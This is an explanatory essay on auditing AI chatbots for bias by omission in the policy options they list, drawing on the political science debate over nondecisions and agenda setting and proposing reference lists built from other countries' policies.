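# Detecting bias by omission in the policy options AI models present

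## What it means for a model to leave out a policy option

An AI model shows bias by omission when it regularly leaves out relevant policy options of one kind, and limited space or weak evidence doesn't fully explain the pattern. Journalism scholars have long used the phrase for news stories that mislead by leaving things out, even when every sentence is true. The same problem arises when someone asks a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok what a government could do about homelessness or drug deaths, because the answer is usually a short list. Readers can dispute the options on the list, but if they have never heard of a missing option, they have no reason to look for it.

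### Officials who put policy questions to chatbots

The best-documented case involves Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, whose ChatGPT records New Scientist obtained under freedom-of-information law and reported on in March 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2025) to a later request points to the copy of that release on the government's website. Kyle had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. According to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*, the answer cited limited awareness, regulatory and ethical concerns, a lack of government or institutional support, and limited access to funding. These are causes rather than policy options, but a list of causes largely determines the list of remedies, and three of these four directly suggest a government programme.

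In *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) doubted that the question could get a good answer. He expected, at best, a rough average of what people had published before the model's training data ended, probably in September 2023. He also had reservations about newer tools that search the web and write long reports, because such reports can suffer from "misinformation by omission which is very difficult to spot". He added that readers cannot tell from the logs how much Kyle relied on the answers. A government spokesperson said that the chatbot did not replace officials' advice.

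Ulf Kristersson, as Swedish prime minister, came closer to asking outright for a list of policy options. *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) reports an August 2025 interview in which he said that he often turned to AI tools for a second opinion, with questions such as "What have others done?" According to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*, his spokesman replied to critics that the questions concerned general considerations and involved no sensitive information.

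Evidence about the White House is thinner. *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026) cites an official who was present when Donald Trump spent hours in December 2025 questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, about his presidency and legacy. A letter from House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026), a partisan document that rests on press reports, adds that Trump asked how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of President Nicolás Maduro, and that Grok predicted many would celebrate. American forces captured Maduro a few weeks later. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that no evidence shows the chatbot determined the operation. The lawmakers want the White House to preserve the prompts and answers. Checking for omissions would require the same records, because one quoted sentence cannot show what the full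 answer left out.

Below the level of presidents and ministers, AI use is more routine. According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, Singapore's government gives its officials a tool called Ideathon for generating ideas, with a setting for how creative the answers should be. In Sweden, Delaryd (2026), in *Allt fler motioner skrivs med AI*, reported that nearly one in ten motions in the last parliamentary session, about 300 proposals, contained AI-written text, and that no politician had disclosed it. The study behind those figures, *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), ran motions through a classifier both whole and paragraph by paragraph, and used texts from before ChatGPT's release to measure false alarms. This kind of method can show that a chatbot supplied the wording, but not whether it also supplied the proposal, which matters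 more here.

### How a language model produces a list

A language model writes from left to right, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens *j*

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *T* is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities less or more even. Suppose each option is a single token, and one has a 90 percent chance of opening the list at a temperature of 1 while another has 10 percent. The split becomes 75 to 25 at a temperature of 2 and about 99 to 1 at 0.5.

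Because a model samples each word according to probabilities, the same question asked twice can produce two different lists. Each item also depends on the items before it, so a list that opens with three medical measures will probably continue with a fourth. An option is missing either because its words never became likely enough or because the model happened to sample other words. The process has no built-in step in which the model surveys every known option and removes some. Many recent models first write out their reasoning, which may include options that the final answer omits, but they generate that reasoning in the same way.

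The wording of a prompt affects which policy options a model is likely to present. "How can we save lives?" and "How can we tackle drugs?" lead it to draw on different bodies of text, and a request for three ideas rules out a fourth regardless of what the model has learned. Willison's remedy for Kyle's question was to ask the model instead to brainstorm possible reasons, identify people worth interviewing, and search for recent credible studies.

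Training sets the scores. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which favours options that people write about often. In a later stage, called post-training or alignment, they train it further on example answers and on judgements of which answers are better. This moves probability towards the kind of answer that the judges prefer or the developer's guidelines call for. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) says this stage "requires a commitment to a specific set of values". An option can therefore be common in the training text but rare in the model's answers.

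An experiment outside politics shows how narrow models' answers can be. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) gave ten models prompts such as a request for a short story about a well-known chemist, and compared the names in the responses with Wikipedia's lists for each profession. In ten tries at a prompt, models produced on average between 1.9 and 4 different valid names. All the models together covered between 2 and 24 percent of the Wikipedia lists, depending on the profession. Raising the temperature did little to widen the range, so Singapore's creativity setting may have the same limitation if it works in a similar way. By contrast, with the number of responses held at ten, asking for several names at once recovered a median of 51 more names across all the prompts, and follow-up requests for alternatives recovered 83 more.

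These figures need some discounting when applied to policy. A story has room for one chemist, while an answer about policy usually has room for several options, and nobody expects a chatbot to name every chemist on a Wikipedia list. But the general pattern carries over to policy. Repeated answers cluster on a few famous items, and much of what a model can produce appears only when the user presses for it.

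### A worked example: overdose deaths

In an invented case, a minister asks a model how to reduce deaths from drug overdoses, and an analyst checks the answer against ten policy options.

| No. | Option | What it involves | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Naloxone distribution | Handing out a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses | Yes |
| 2 | Methadone or buprenorphine treatment | Prescribing a longer-acting opioid in place of street drugs | Yes |
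| 3 | Abstinence-based residential treatment | Live-in programmes that aim to end all drug use | Yes |
| 4 | Public education | Campaigns about the risks | Yes |
| 5 | Prescribing limits | Caps on the opioids that doctors may prescribe | Yes |
| 6 | Enforcement against traffickers | Policing and prosecuting suppliers | No |
| 7 | Supervised consumption rooms | Premises where people take their own drugs with trained staff at hand | No |
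| 8 | Heroin-assisted treatment | Prescribing pharmaceutical heroin for use in a clinic | No |
| 9 | Decriminalised possession with referral | Sending people caught with drugs to a health or social service instead of a court | No |
| 10 | Compulsory treatment | Ordering people into treatment against their will | No |

Each row is a *policy option*, a distinct course of action a government could take on a stated problem, described precisely enough that two readers would agree on whether a text mentions it. "Expand treatment" would be too vague, because one reader would tick option 2, another option 3, and a third both. The ten rows form the *reference list*, which the analyst uses to check an answer for missing options.

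*Coverage* is the share of the reference list that an answer, or a set of answers, mentions, here 5/10. *Validity* is the share of the options in the answer that belong to the reference list, here 5/5. These correspond to recall and precision in the evaluation of search engines. An analyst needs both because a model could raise its coverage by listing everything that might help. When Kirsten and colleagues kept pressing models for new names, for example, 71 percent of those Qwen 2.5 produced were invalid. They also set a threshold for coverage, a minimum number of valid answers below which they call the result narrow. This minimum can vary with the context and with what users expect.

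An option's *mention rate* is the share of repeated answers to a question in which the option appears. For example, an option that appears in 19 of 20 answers has a mention rate of 95 percent.

All of these measures except the mention rate depend on who drew up the reference list. If the minister's answer had also proposed drug checking, a service that tests people's drugs for dangerous contents, validity would have dropped to 5/6, but only because the list leaves out a real policy. Removing options 8, 9 and 10 from the list as too remote from the minister's situation would raise coverage to 5/7, even though the answer stayed the same. Much of the disagreement about omission is about what belongs on the list.

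### Why most tests for bias miss a gap

The minister's answer would pass nearly every standard test for bias. It contains no slurs or stereotypes, favors no party, and lists five real measures. Wingate and colleagues observe that the field's best-known tests all check for the presence of something. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs check for stereotypes, RealToxicityPrompts for toxic language, and other tests for political opinions. Wingate and colleagues' own benchmark checks whether chatbots bring up religion when people ask for everyday moral advice.

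The preference has a practical cause. A grader can find an insult by reading only the answer, but to find an omission, the grader has to compare the answer with something outside it, which somebody must first choose. Designers of ordinary bias tests can simply label a sentence as a stereotype. A test for omission, as Wingate and colleagues put it, has to find "some new source of ground truth", because every answer is finite and must leave something out.

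### Which omissions count

The minister's answer listed five of the ten options, the most a five-item answer could cover. Its coverage of 5/10 measures only omission. Bias depends on which five options are missing and whether the same ones are missing every time.

Suppose the minister's staff ask the question a hundred times and always get five of the ten options. If the model picked the five at random each time, every option would have a mention rate of around 50 percent. If it always gave options 1 to 5, their mention rates would be 100 percent and the others' would be zero. Coverage in any single answer is 5/10 in both cases, but in the second case no one reading the answers would see consumption rooms or compulsory treatment mentioned.

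Even a consistent pattern of omissions may have an innocent explanation. A model that always gave the five best-supported measures would leave out the same five each time, and few people would call that bias. That explanation fails if, for instance, heroin-assisted treatment has stronger evidence behind it than public education. Options 7, 8 and 9 tend to draw criticism from conservatives, while options 6 and 10 rely on coercion, which many progressives distrust, so a preference for uncontroversial options explains the omissions better than a simple lean to the left or right. A habit of treating overdose as a question for the health department could also explain why police are missing, but hardly why heroin clinics are. A single answer is not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

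Leaving out a policy option has little to do with what psychologists call "omission bias", a preference for inaction in which people tend to judge harm they cause by acting as worse than equal harm they allow. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models for this bias with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a friend either waits for permission to put down a badly injured deer or will do it unless someone objects. A model that answers "no" both times, declining to give permission and declining to object, has favoured inaction regardless of what happens to the deer. The rate of such double refusals ranged from 6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent for Gemma 3 12B. None of the eight was among the leading models of 2026.

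The two faults can occur separately. A model could list all ten overdose measures and then advise the minister to wait, which might be omission bias even though the list is complete. It could also urge immediate action on options 1 to 5 and never mention the other five. The fault in the second case, if it is one, is leaving those options out, and political scientists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether anyone can study options that never come up.

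## The dispute over whether options that never come up can be studied

The dispute grew out of an argument about who runs American cities. In the 1950s the sociologists C. Wright Mills and Floyd Hunter claimed that small elites held most of the power. Hunter studied a city of half a million people and reported that its most powerful men used local associations, from luncheon clubs to fraternal orders, to suppress public discussion of any issue they had not approved. If he was right, many of the city's political issues were never raised in public.

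Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, answered in 1958 that neither man had checked his claim against a series of actual decisions. Dahl and his allies became known as pluralists because they found power spread among many groups. Lukes (2005) took part in the dispute he recounts in *Power*, which reprints his 1974 essay criticising both the pluralists and their first opponents.

### Who wins when a city decides

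Dahl argued that before speaking of a ruling elite, a researcher had to identify a well-defined group, collect a fair sample of key decisions in which its preferences clashed with those of other groups, and show that it regularly won. In *Who Governs?* (1961), he took a similar approach to New Haven, Connecticut, studying decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and political nominations. For each decision, he recorded who proposed the alternative that the city adopted, who vetoed someone else's, and whose proposals failed. He considered the people with the largest share of the successes the most influential.

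Different people prevailed in different fields. The rich and the socially prominent did not form a single group either. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, points out that Dahl's criteria yielded 231 social notables and 238 economic notables, with only 24 people on both lists. Merelman, in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power*, describes the appeal of this kind of work: the pluralists "studied actual behavior, stressed operational definitions, and turned up evidence".

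The weakness of Dahl's method is that it starts after most of the narrowing has happened, because he held that a political issue hardly exists until a significant part of the politically active population pays attention to it. Suppose he had studied how an invented city responded to overdose deaths. He would have recorded who won the vote on naloxone and who lost the one on public education. If nobody had proposed heroin-assisted treatment, his data would not have included it. He was aware of the problem, since one of his rough measures of influence was how often a person starts a policy that meets no opposition. But Lukes argues that this insight contradicts the pluralists' own framework, which requires open conflict before power can be observed.

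### Keeping an issue off the agenda

E. E. Schattschneider, another American political scientist, had already argued in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". Whoever decides what a choice is about decides much of the result before anyone votes. He added that every organisation favours some conflicts and suppresses others, which he called the "mobilization of bias". Political scientists now use *agenda setting* to mean influence over which problems and options receive attention, rather than over the choice among them.

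Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz turned this idea against Dahl. Their article "Two Faces of Power" (1962) accepted much of the pluralist criticism of Hunter but argued that the pluralists had seen only one face of power. People also exercise power when they build up values and procedures that confine public debate to matters harmless to them. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) defined this second face as nondecision-making, which occurs when dominant values, accepted rules, power relations and the instruments of force, "singly or in combination", prevent grievances from growing into issues that call for a decision.

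Bachrach and Baratz take their example from Springdale, a small town that the sociologists Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman had studied. The school administrators there had serious complaints but kept quiet, though nobody had turned them down, because they knew that the town had rural values, settled everything by unanimous vote and had few professionals among its leaders. Bachrach and Baratz conceded that no one can observe a nondecision directly, but maintained that a researcher can observe both the unspoken complaint and the rules and values that discourage people from voicing it.

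Springdale also provides evidence for the other side. Wolfinger notes that members of its Community Club pressed the village board to act. When a measure had gathered enough support, the board gave way because its members feared that a rival slate would unseat them. The leaders were therefore anticipating voters' reactions, just as school administrators anticipated theirs.

Bachrach and Baratz later changed their definition. Their book *Power and Poverty* (1970) defines a *nondecision* as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. It may stifle a demand before anyone voices it, keep it private, or kill it before it reaches the people who could act on it. If these fail, officials can ruin the policy while carrying it out. According to Lukes, Bachrach and Baratz made the change in response to critics who said that nobody could verify a non-event.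 The new definition gave researchers something to look for, but it no longer fitted Springdale, where the administrators kept their complaints to themselves without anyone having decided anything about them.

Options can also disappear without anyone defending a privilege. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in and around the US federal government. He compared the ideas circulating among specialists to a primeval soup, in which many float about and few survive. The survivors tend to be technically workable, fit the specialists' values, and look likely to get past later obstacles such as the budget, public opinion and the politicians who must approve them.

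In Kingdon's account, a short list of options can be normal and even healthy, because somebody has to discard bad ideas. But his conditions for an idea's survival include both merit and acceptability. Specialists might drop heroin-assisted treatment because it costs too much for each life saved, or because they expect voters to hate it. The first reason concerns the policy itself, while the second is very close to what Schattschneider meant by the mobilization of bias. The finished list of options looks the same in either case.

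### Silence that resembles agreement

Bachrach and Baratz held that a researcher who finds no conflict, open or hidden, must presume that people agree with the way things are. Lukes thought this was an arbitrary place to stop. He argued that the most effective use of power prevents conflict from arising in the first place. People may accept their situation because they value it, because they think it natural, or because "they can see or imagine no alternative to it". Lukes called this way of preventing conflict the third dimension of power. In his scheme, Dahl's approach was one-dimensional and Bachrach and Baratz's was two-dimensional.

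| View | What the researcher looks for | If a city's politicians never discuss heroin clinics |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional (Dahl) | Winners and losers in actual decisions | No issue arose, so there is nothing to score |
| Two-dimensional (Bachrach and Baratz) | Grievances that failed to become issues, and what stopped them | Power was at work if, say, doctors wanted clinics but rules or fear of officials kept the proposal from coming up |
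| Three-dimensional (Lukes) | What people would have wanted under other conditions | Power may have been at work even if nobody wanted clinics |

Each row of the table lets a researcher detect more than the row above it, but also requires more proof. Lukes accepts that a researcher has to give grounds for thinking that people would otherwise have wanted or done something different, and has to identify how a person or institution prevented it.

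Lukes suggests looking at moments when control loosens, such as Czechoslovakia in 1968, and at what people do when a chance of escape appears. One of his examples is the Indian caste system, which outsiders often took for a case of real agreement on values. Lower castes repeatedly adopted the customs of the Brahmins, the highest caste, to raise their status, although the rules forbade it. At various times, large numbers of Untouchables converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which offered hope of escape from caste. Lukes admits that such evidence is never conclusive. The adoption of Brahmin customs is also ambiguous, since people who climb a hierarchy may accept it, and he considers the conversions stronger evidence.

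### How Crenson made a non-issue visible

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) comes closest to meeting both burdens. Crenson wanted to know why many American cities had failed for so long to make a political issue of their dirty air. According to Lukes, who admires the book, Crenson began with the innocent explanations and found that neither the amount of pollution nor the social make-up of the population could by itself account for the differences between cities.

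He then compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana. Gary and East Chicago were equally polluted and had similar populations, but East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949 and Gary not until 1962. His argument depends mostly on this comparison. A researcher who studied only Gary in the 1950s would find a council that was not discussing smoke, and acting on smoke would be one of countless things the city might have done. The comparison singles out that option because a very similar city had taken it, and it shows that Gary went thirteen years longer without acting.

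East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation, whereas Gary had a strong party organisation and one dominant employer, US Steel, which had built the city and on which its prosperity depended. Crenson found that for a long time the company's reputation for power alone kept anyone from raising the subject. For some years after that, attempts to raise it failed. The threat of federal or state action finally helped to force a decision, and even then US Steel influenced the ordinance's content without taking any action.

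US Steel executives almost never opposed the campaigners openly. One activist recalled that they would "agree that air pollution was terrible, and pat you on the head", then do nothing either way. He thought an open fight would have achieved something. A researcher using Dahl's method would have credited the company with no vetoes or victories.

Crenson next tested the explanation using interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Air pollution tended not to become a major issue where industry had a reputation for power, and it was also less likely to become one where industry stayed silent about dirty air. Strong party organisations generally hindered the issue too, because party bosses trade in favours to particular people, while clean air benefits everybody a little. Where industry looked powerful, though, a strong party improved the issue's chances, since the party could use the issue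 to bargain for industrial influence. He also found that issues compete for attention, with dirty air receiving less in cities preoccupied with business and industrial development.

These results are good evidence that non-issues have causes a researcher can trace, but weaker evidence about why the issue took so long to come up in Gary. The two cities differed in two respects, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. The finding about parties is also hard to reconcile with the case study, which gives a strong party in a city with a very powerful company as one reason for the delay. The interviews measured reputations for power, which pluralists had refused to accept as evidence from Hunter, although Crenson linked those reputations to whether the issue came up, which he could check.

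Jobs pose a more serious difficulty. Lukes argues that the people of Gary would surely have preferred not to be poisoned, but he always adds the condition that clean air would not have meant unemployment. In a city with one main employer, residents may well have doubted that. The Indiana Historical Bureau's history of a local smelting plant, *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018), quotes Carl Weigand, an air pollution official in the same region, who complained in 1969 that a company could sometimes avoid enforcement just by calling a councilman or city hall and mentioning that it could move. Such a call is an exercise of power in the strictest sense, because it carries a threat. But it also gives a steelworker an understandable reason to put up with smoke, and an outsider should hesitate to call the choice false if the worker has weighed the smoke against a wage.

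### Too many things never happen

Nelson Polsby, a pluralist who had worked with Dahl, made the best-known objection in 1963. He argued that every event has infinitely many alternatives that did not occur, so someone must decide which ones matter. He accepted studying outcomes that a significant number of people in the community had wanted but failed to get, and he thought ordinary research on decisions had a reasonable chance of finding these if people pursued them openly. He would not accept non-events that outside observers had picked without regard to what residents wanted, because the choice was likely to bias the result.

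The argument that there are infinitely many unraised options to study fails once a researcher states a rule for choosing among them. Bachrach and Baratz started from grievances, and Crenson started from what comparable cities had done. Each rule produces a finite number of cases. Likewise, an analyst can defend each row of a table of ten options for addressing overdose deaths, even though nobody could list everything a government might do. Polsby's worry about outsiders still applies, because the rule determines the answer, just as the choice of rows determined the minister's coverage.

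Pluralists had a milder version of the same problem, because they had to decide which decisions were important enough to study. Wolfinger concedes in a footnote that neither Polsby nor Andrew McFarland, who added further criteria, gave a threshold for separating important issues from unimportant ones.

Wolfinger complained that researchers could make the idea of a nondecision fit whatever they already believed. His evidence was Bachrach and Baratz's fieldwork in Baltimore, which had counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. When the main business association warmly supported racial integration, they counted that too, arguing that it deepened the split between middle-class and militant black residents. If every possible action by the powerful can be counted as a nondecision, no evidence can count against the idea.

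This criticism is fair when applied to the 1970 definition, which Wolfinger thought too broad to be useful, though he mainly discussed the earlier articles. It is weaker against Crenson, because he could have found that industry's reputation made no difference. Researchers can avoid the problem by deciding, before they look, what would count as an omission and what would not.

There is also some evidence that methods shaped findings on both sides. Merelman cites a review in which the sociologist John Walton reported that researchers who studied decisions tended to find dispersed power, while those who asked about reputations tended to find elites. Differences between the places they studied explained only part of this. Anyone checking a list of policy options for omissions has reason to expect that the standard they use will likewise affect which gaps they find.

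### What silence can prove

Even if everyone agrees on which option is missing, its absence may reflect consent. Wolfinger argued that if a theory predicts that people in a certain position will protest, and they do not, then either power has silenced them or the theory is wrong. A researcher cannot tell which from their silence alone.

New Haven shows how the same silence can support opposite conclusions. The mayor, Richard Lee, had set up a Citizens Action Commission that included many prominent businessmen, and it never objected to his plans for rebuilding the city. Dahl took this as part of his evidence that business did not dominate. Bachrach and Baratz suggested that the commission, or the interests behind it, might have been so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would dislike. Wolfinger, who had observed Lee directly, replied that many residents thought the mayor controlled the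 commission. He also reports that by 1966 New Haven's urban renewal programme came to $790.25 per resident, against an average of $53.51 for all cities, which does not suggest that Lee kept to safe proposals. Both sides had agreed about the silence from the start, so the argument advanced through evidence about the people involved and what they did.

Powerful people may also keep quiet. In Seattle, Delbert Miller identified a group of big businessmen as the city's power structure by asking around. Most of them favoured a proposed right-to-work law, a measure against compulsory union membership, but Wolfinger reports that they were afraid to say so in public, and the proposal failed. A reputation for power was apparently enough in Gary, but it gave the Seattle businessmen little advantage over organised labour. Merelman concludes that demonstrated power, past and present, is the least fallible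 guide to what people expect of one another.

The pluralists also doubted that anyone could collect the necessary data. Bachrach and Baratz had warned that direct questions would help little, because people might be unaware of what was happening, want to hide it, or be too preoccupied with defeat. Yet they ran a sample survey in Baltimore, and Wolfinger complains that their book barely mentions the results. At the time of his article, he knew of no empirical study devoted explicitly to nondecisions, though Crenson's book came out the same year.

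Lukes replies that power may have been at work in a case even if a researcher can't show it, so the pluralists were wrong to conclude that it was absent because it was hard to study. He is right, but that difficulty doesn't justify assuming that power was present either.

John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) goes further by examining how people came to be silent. Gaventa studied an Appalachian valley where an absentee company owned most of the land and the residents, though poor, rarely protested. He traced how the company had acquired its position and how earlier challenges had ended. He also found that residents voiced complaints about land and taxes once new local organisations and outside allies had made doing so less hopeless. In his account, people stop trying after repeated defeats, and an observer who arrives later mistakes their silence for contentment.

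This is probably the best answer to the argument from consent, because it gives a way to tell resignation from agreement. If people are content, making it easier or safer to speak should change little. But outside allies may persuade people as well as free them to speak, so a researcher who sees new demands after organisers arrive still has to ask whether people already had those demands.

By the end of 1971 the two sides were closer than their tone suggested. Frederick Frey, a political scientist sympathetic to the idea of nondecisions, did not present his reply to Wolfinger as another attack. Frey (1971), in *Comment*, says that the dispute had produced valuable ideas about method, especially in its earlier stages. Wolfinger (1971), in *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"*, says the two men agreed that Bachrach and Baratz's research procedures were unsatisfactory, that policy-making could usefully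 be studied one issue at a time, and that nobody should use nondecisions to attack Dahl. He adds that he knew of no researcher who denied that a study limited to open conflict will miss many exercises of power. The remaining practical question was how to study the ones it missed. Wolfinger had mentioned in a footnote McFarland's suggestion that comparison might identify non-events in a particular place.

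### The stories a newspaper did not run

Researchers on news bias faced a similar problem. In *Media Bias in Presidential Elections* (2000), Dave D'Alessio and Mike Allen combined 59 quantitative studies of American campaigns since 1948. They distinguished three kinds of bias. Coverage bias is a difference in how much space or time each party receives. Statement bias is a difference in how favourable the reporting is to each party. Gatekeeping bias is a tendency to select stories that suit one party.

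A researcher can measure space and tone from what an outlet published. Selection is harder to measure because it also depends on the stories that editors turned down, and hardly anyone has a record of those. Across all the studies, D'Alessio and Allen found no significant bias in newspapers, almost none in news magazines, and small biases in coverage and statements on network television. These results are reassuring about the stories that ran, but they are much weaker evidence about bias in which stories editors rejected.

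In *Media Bias by the Numbers* (2013), Tim Groeling treats this unobserved population of possible stories as one of the two main obstacles in the field, alongside the subjectivity of judging what is biased. Counting the good and bad stories an outlet runs about a president does not overcome the first obstacle, because ten bad stories and two good ones could reflect either the outlet's hostility or a bad month for the president.

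Some researchers have avoided the problem by studying a small part of the news where every potential story is known. Groeling had done this himself in *Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (2008). American television networks commission their own polls on presidential approval, and each decides which results to report on its evening news. The polls exist whether or not they air, so he could compare those a network reported with those it left out. Fox's choices leaned in the opposite direction from those of the three older networks. Matthew Baum and Groeling did something similar with news agency reports, which were available to everyone, by checking which ones political websites picked up.

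This approach gains certainty but loses scope. Approval polls are a small part of the news, and a network might cover them fairly while ignoring strikes or prisons. Polsby's objection also still applies to a small degree, since the researcher decides that polls are worth watching. But readers can inspect that decision, and the comparison no longer depends on a guess about which stories were available to editors. A reference list of policy options works the same way, because readers can inspect the list and researchers can compare a model's answers with it instead of guessing which options the model could have included.

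### From city councils to language models

Language models remove the obstacle that troubled Wolfinger most, the shortage of data. Crenson could not rerun the 1950s in Gary without US Steel, so he compared two cities that differed in at least two ways. An analyst can put the minister's question to a model a thousand times, repeat this with only one word changed, and compare the mention rates. In Springdale, a researcher depended on what school administrators were willing to admit. With a model, the analyst can ask about heroin-assisted treatment by name to find out whether a model that never mentions the option unprompted can describe it correctly.

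A thousand answers from one model can establish how regular a pattern is, but they give little idea of where it came from. To trace a cause in training, a researcher would want models that differ in one stage of it. Developers can produce such models, but outsiders usually can't. Competing commercial models differ from each other in far more ways than Gary and East Chicago do.

Asking a model the same question many times also doesn't answer Polsby's objection. If the reference list leaves out drug checking, the analyst won't count it as omitted, even if a thousand answers never mention it. The analyst's choice of list matters as much as it did in 1963, and a large sample can make a badly chosen list look more scientific than it is.

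The argument about silence as consent also changes, because it now concerns the silence of the minister who reads the model's answer. A model that leaves out consumption rooms has not agreed to anything, and there is no reason to suppose that it has a grievance. The minister's silence resembles Lukes's case of people who can imagine no alternative, and it carries the same burden of proof. An analyst must show that the minister would have considered the option if the answer had included it. An experiment can test this directly by giving some people a fuller list than others, which was never possible in Gary.

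Bachrach and Baratz's concept of power fits less well. It requires a conflict of values, compliance, and fear of a threatened sanction, but a chatbot does not threaten the minister and has no evident stake in drug policy. Their concept of "false" authority fits better. In their scheme, people defer to authority when they believe that good reasons could be given for what they are told, and the authority is false if no such reasons exist. A minister may assume that a model weighed the five missing options and rejected them. But a model can produce its list without weighing them, so there may be no good reasons for their omission.

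If anyone exercises power here, it is more likely to be the developer, or a government that pressures the developer, than the model. Intent is not essential. Lukes allows that people can exercise power without knowing the consequences of their actions, provided that they could have found out. He thinks a drug company that sells a dangerous medicine without testing it properly is exercising power over its customers, but that cigarette makers were not doing so before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By that standard, a developer can't plead ignorance of omissions that a few hundred repeated questions would reveal. Whether the omissions work against anybody's interests is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

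Schattschneider's mobilization of bias applies most easily to AI models, because he attributed it to how people organise things, not to anyone's motives. Training can also favour one kind of option without anyone deciding to leave the others out. To detect this, an analyst still needs a list of options from a source other than the model. Crenson in effect took his from a neighbouring city, and for a question about national policy the nearest equivalent is what other countries have done.

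## Judging a list by what other countries have done

Ulf Kristersson asked a chatbot what others had done, and an analyst can check the answer to that question against the measures other governments have used. For example, if governments have used ten measures against overdose deaths and the answer mentions five, the analyst can say which five are missing and where to find them.

The first argument for this standard is feasibility. If a policy is in force somewhere, at least one government has managed to approve, fund and staff it. No argument can establish that for an untried idea. The standard also largely answers Polsby's worry that outside observers would pick whichever non-events suited them. An analyst can list compulsory treatment because Sweden has it, without approving of it, and a reader who suspects bias can look up the Swedish law. The same standard also admits Swiss heroin clinics,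 which tend to appeal to different people than compulsory treatment does.

### How governments borrow from each other

Political scientists call this kind of search lesson-drawing. In *What is Lesson-Drawing?*, Rose (1991) asked under what circumstances and to what extent a programme that works in one place can transfer to another. In his account, the process starts with scanning programmes in effect elsewhere and ends with estimating what would happen if one of them took effect at home.

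Rose thinks governments start looking at what other countries do when they are dissatisfied with what they have, and that a subjective sense of closeness influences where they look. In another paper, Rose describes this closeness as more psychological than geographical. When Britain began to legislate on race relations in the 1960s, for instance, its policymakers looked to the United States, which had dealt with the subject for much longer.

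With a chatbot, scanning other countries' programmes takes almost no effort. But any later evaluation can cover only the programmes the scan found, so an option missing at the start stays missing. An audit by this standard tests only the scan, because listing an option such as compulsory treatment is not the same as recommending it. The minister may still quickly reject it.

In articles of 1996 and 2000, David Dolowitz and David Marsh widened the subject, which they called policy transfer, to include not only voluntary transfers but also those a government makes under pressure, for instance to satisfy a lender. They wrote that a transfer can fail because the government knows too little about how the original policy works, leaves out a part that made it work, or overlooks differences between the two countries. A minister who relies on a chatbot's one-line description could easily make any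 of these mistakes.

Lodge and James (2003), in *The limitations of 'policy transfer' and 'lesson drawing' for public policy research*, doubted that either concept could be separated from ordinary policymaking, and found their effect on whether policies succeed unclear. The first doubt matters little to an audit, which relies only on the fact that governments look abroad. The second is a bigger problem, because even if fuller lists led ministers to borrow more, they might not govern better as a result.

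### Building the reference list

The analyst first writes down the problem, because its wording determines which policies count as remedies. Needle and syringe programmes, for example, operate in every EU member state, according to the European Union Drugs Agency's annual survey, *European Drug Report 2026*. They are mainly meant to prevent infections, so they belong on a list about the harms of drug use, but probably not on one about overdose deaths.

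The next step is to collect examples of what countries have done, and no single source is enough. The Comparative Agendas Project, an academic network, sorts laws, bills, speeches and other political activity from many countries into a common set of topics. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a database of environmental policy instruments called PINE and a collection of national AI policies. The latter would have been the natural place to check the answer to Peter Kyle's question. The World Health Organization's MiNDbank gathers national documents on mental health and substance use, and the NewClimate Institute's Climate Policy Database does something similar for climate. Harm Reduction International, a campaigning organisation, publishes the most detailed country-by-country table on drugs in *The Global State of Harm Reduction* (2025).

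| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative Agendas Project | Which topics politicians attend to, and when | The options themselves, since a bill to open heroin clinics and a bill to close them can get the same code |
| OECD's PINE | Environmental taxes, tradable permits, subsidies and similar instruments | Most bans and technical standards |
| WHO's MiNDbank | Texts of laws, strategies and plans | Whether anyone carries them out |
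| Climate Policy Database | Climate policies and their status, such as planned, in force or ended | Much of what smaller countries and local governments do |
| EUDA | Drug treatment and harm reduction in the EU, Norway and Türkiye | The rest of the world |
| Harm Reduction International | Which harm reduction measures operate in each country | Policing, compulsory treatment and abstinence programmes |

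The last row matters most for the overdose example. An analyst who relied on that table alone would find rows for naloxone, methadone and consumption rooms but none for the coercive options, and would conclude that a model that never mentioned the police had missed nothing. The best protection is to combine sources whose makers had different aims. Topic codes can also mislead. The Comparative Agendas Project files drug treatment under health and trafficking under law and crime, so a search of only the health topic would miss policies on trafficking and repeat the kind of omission an audit should detect.

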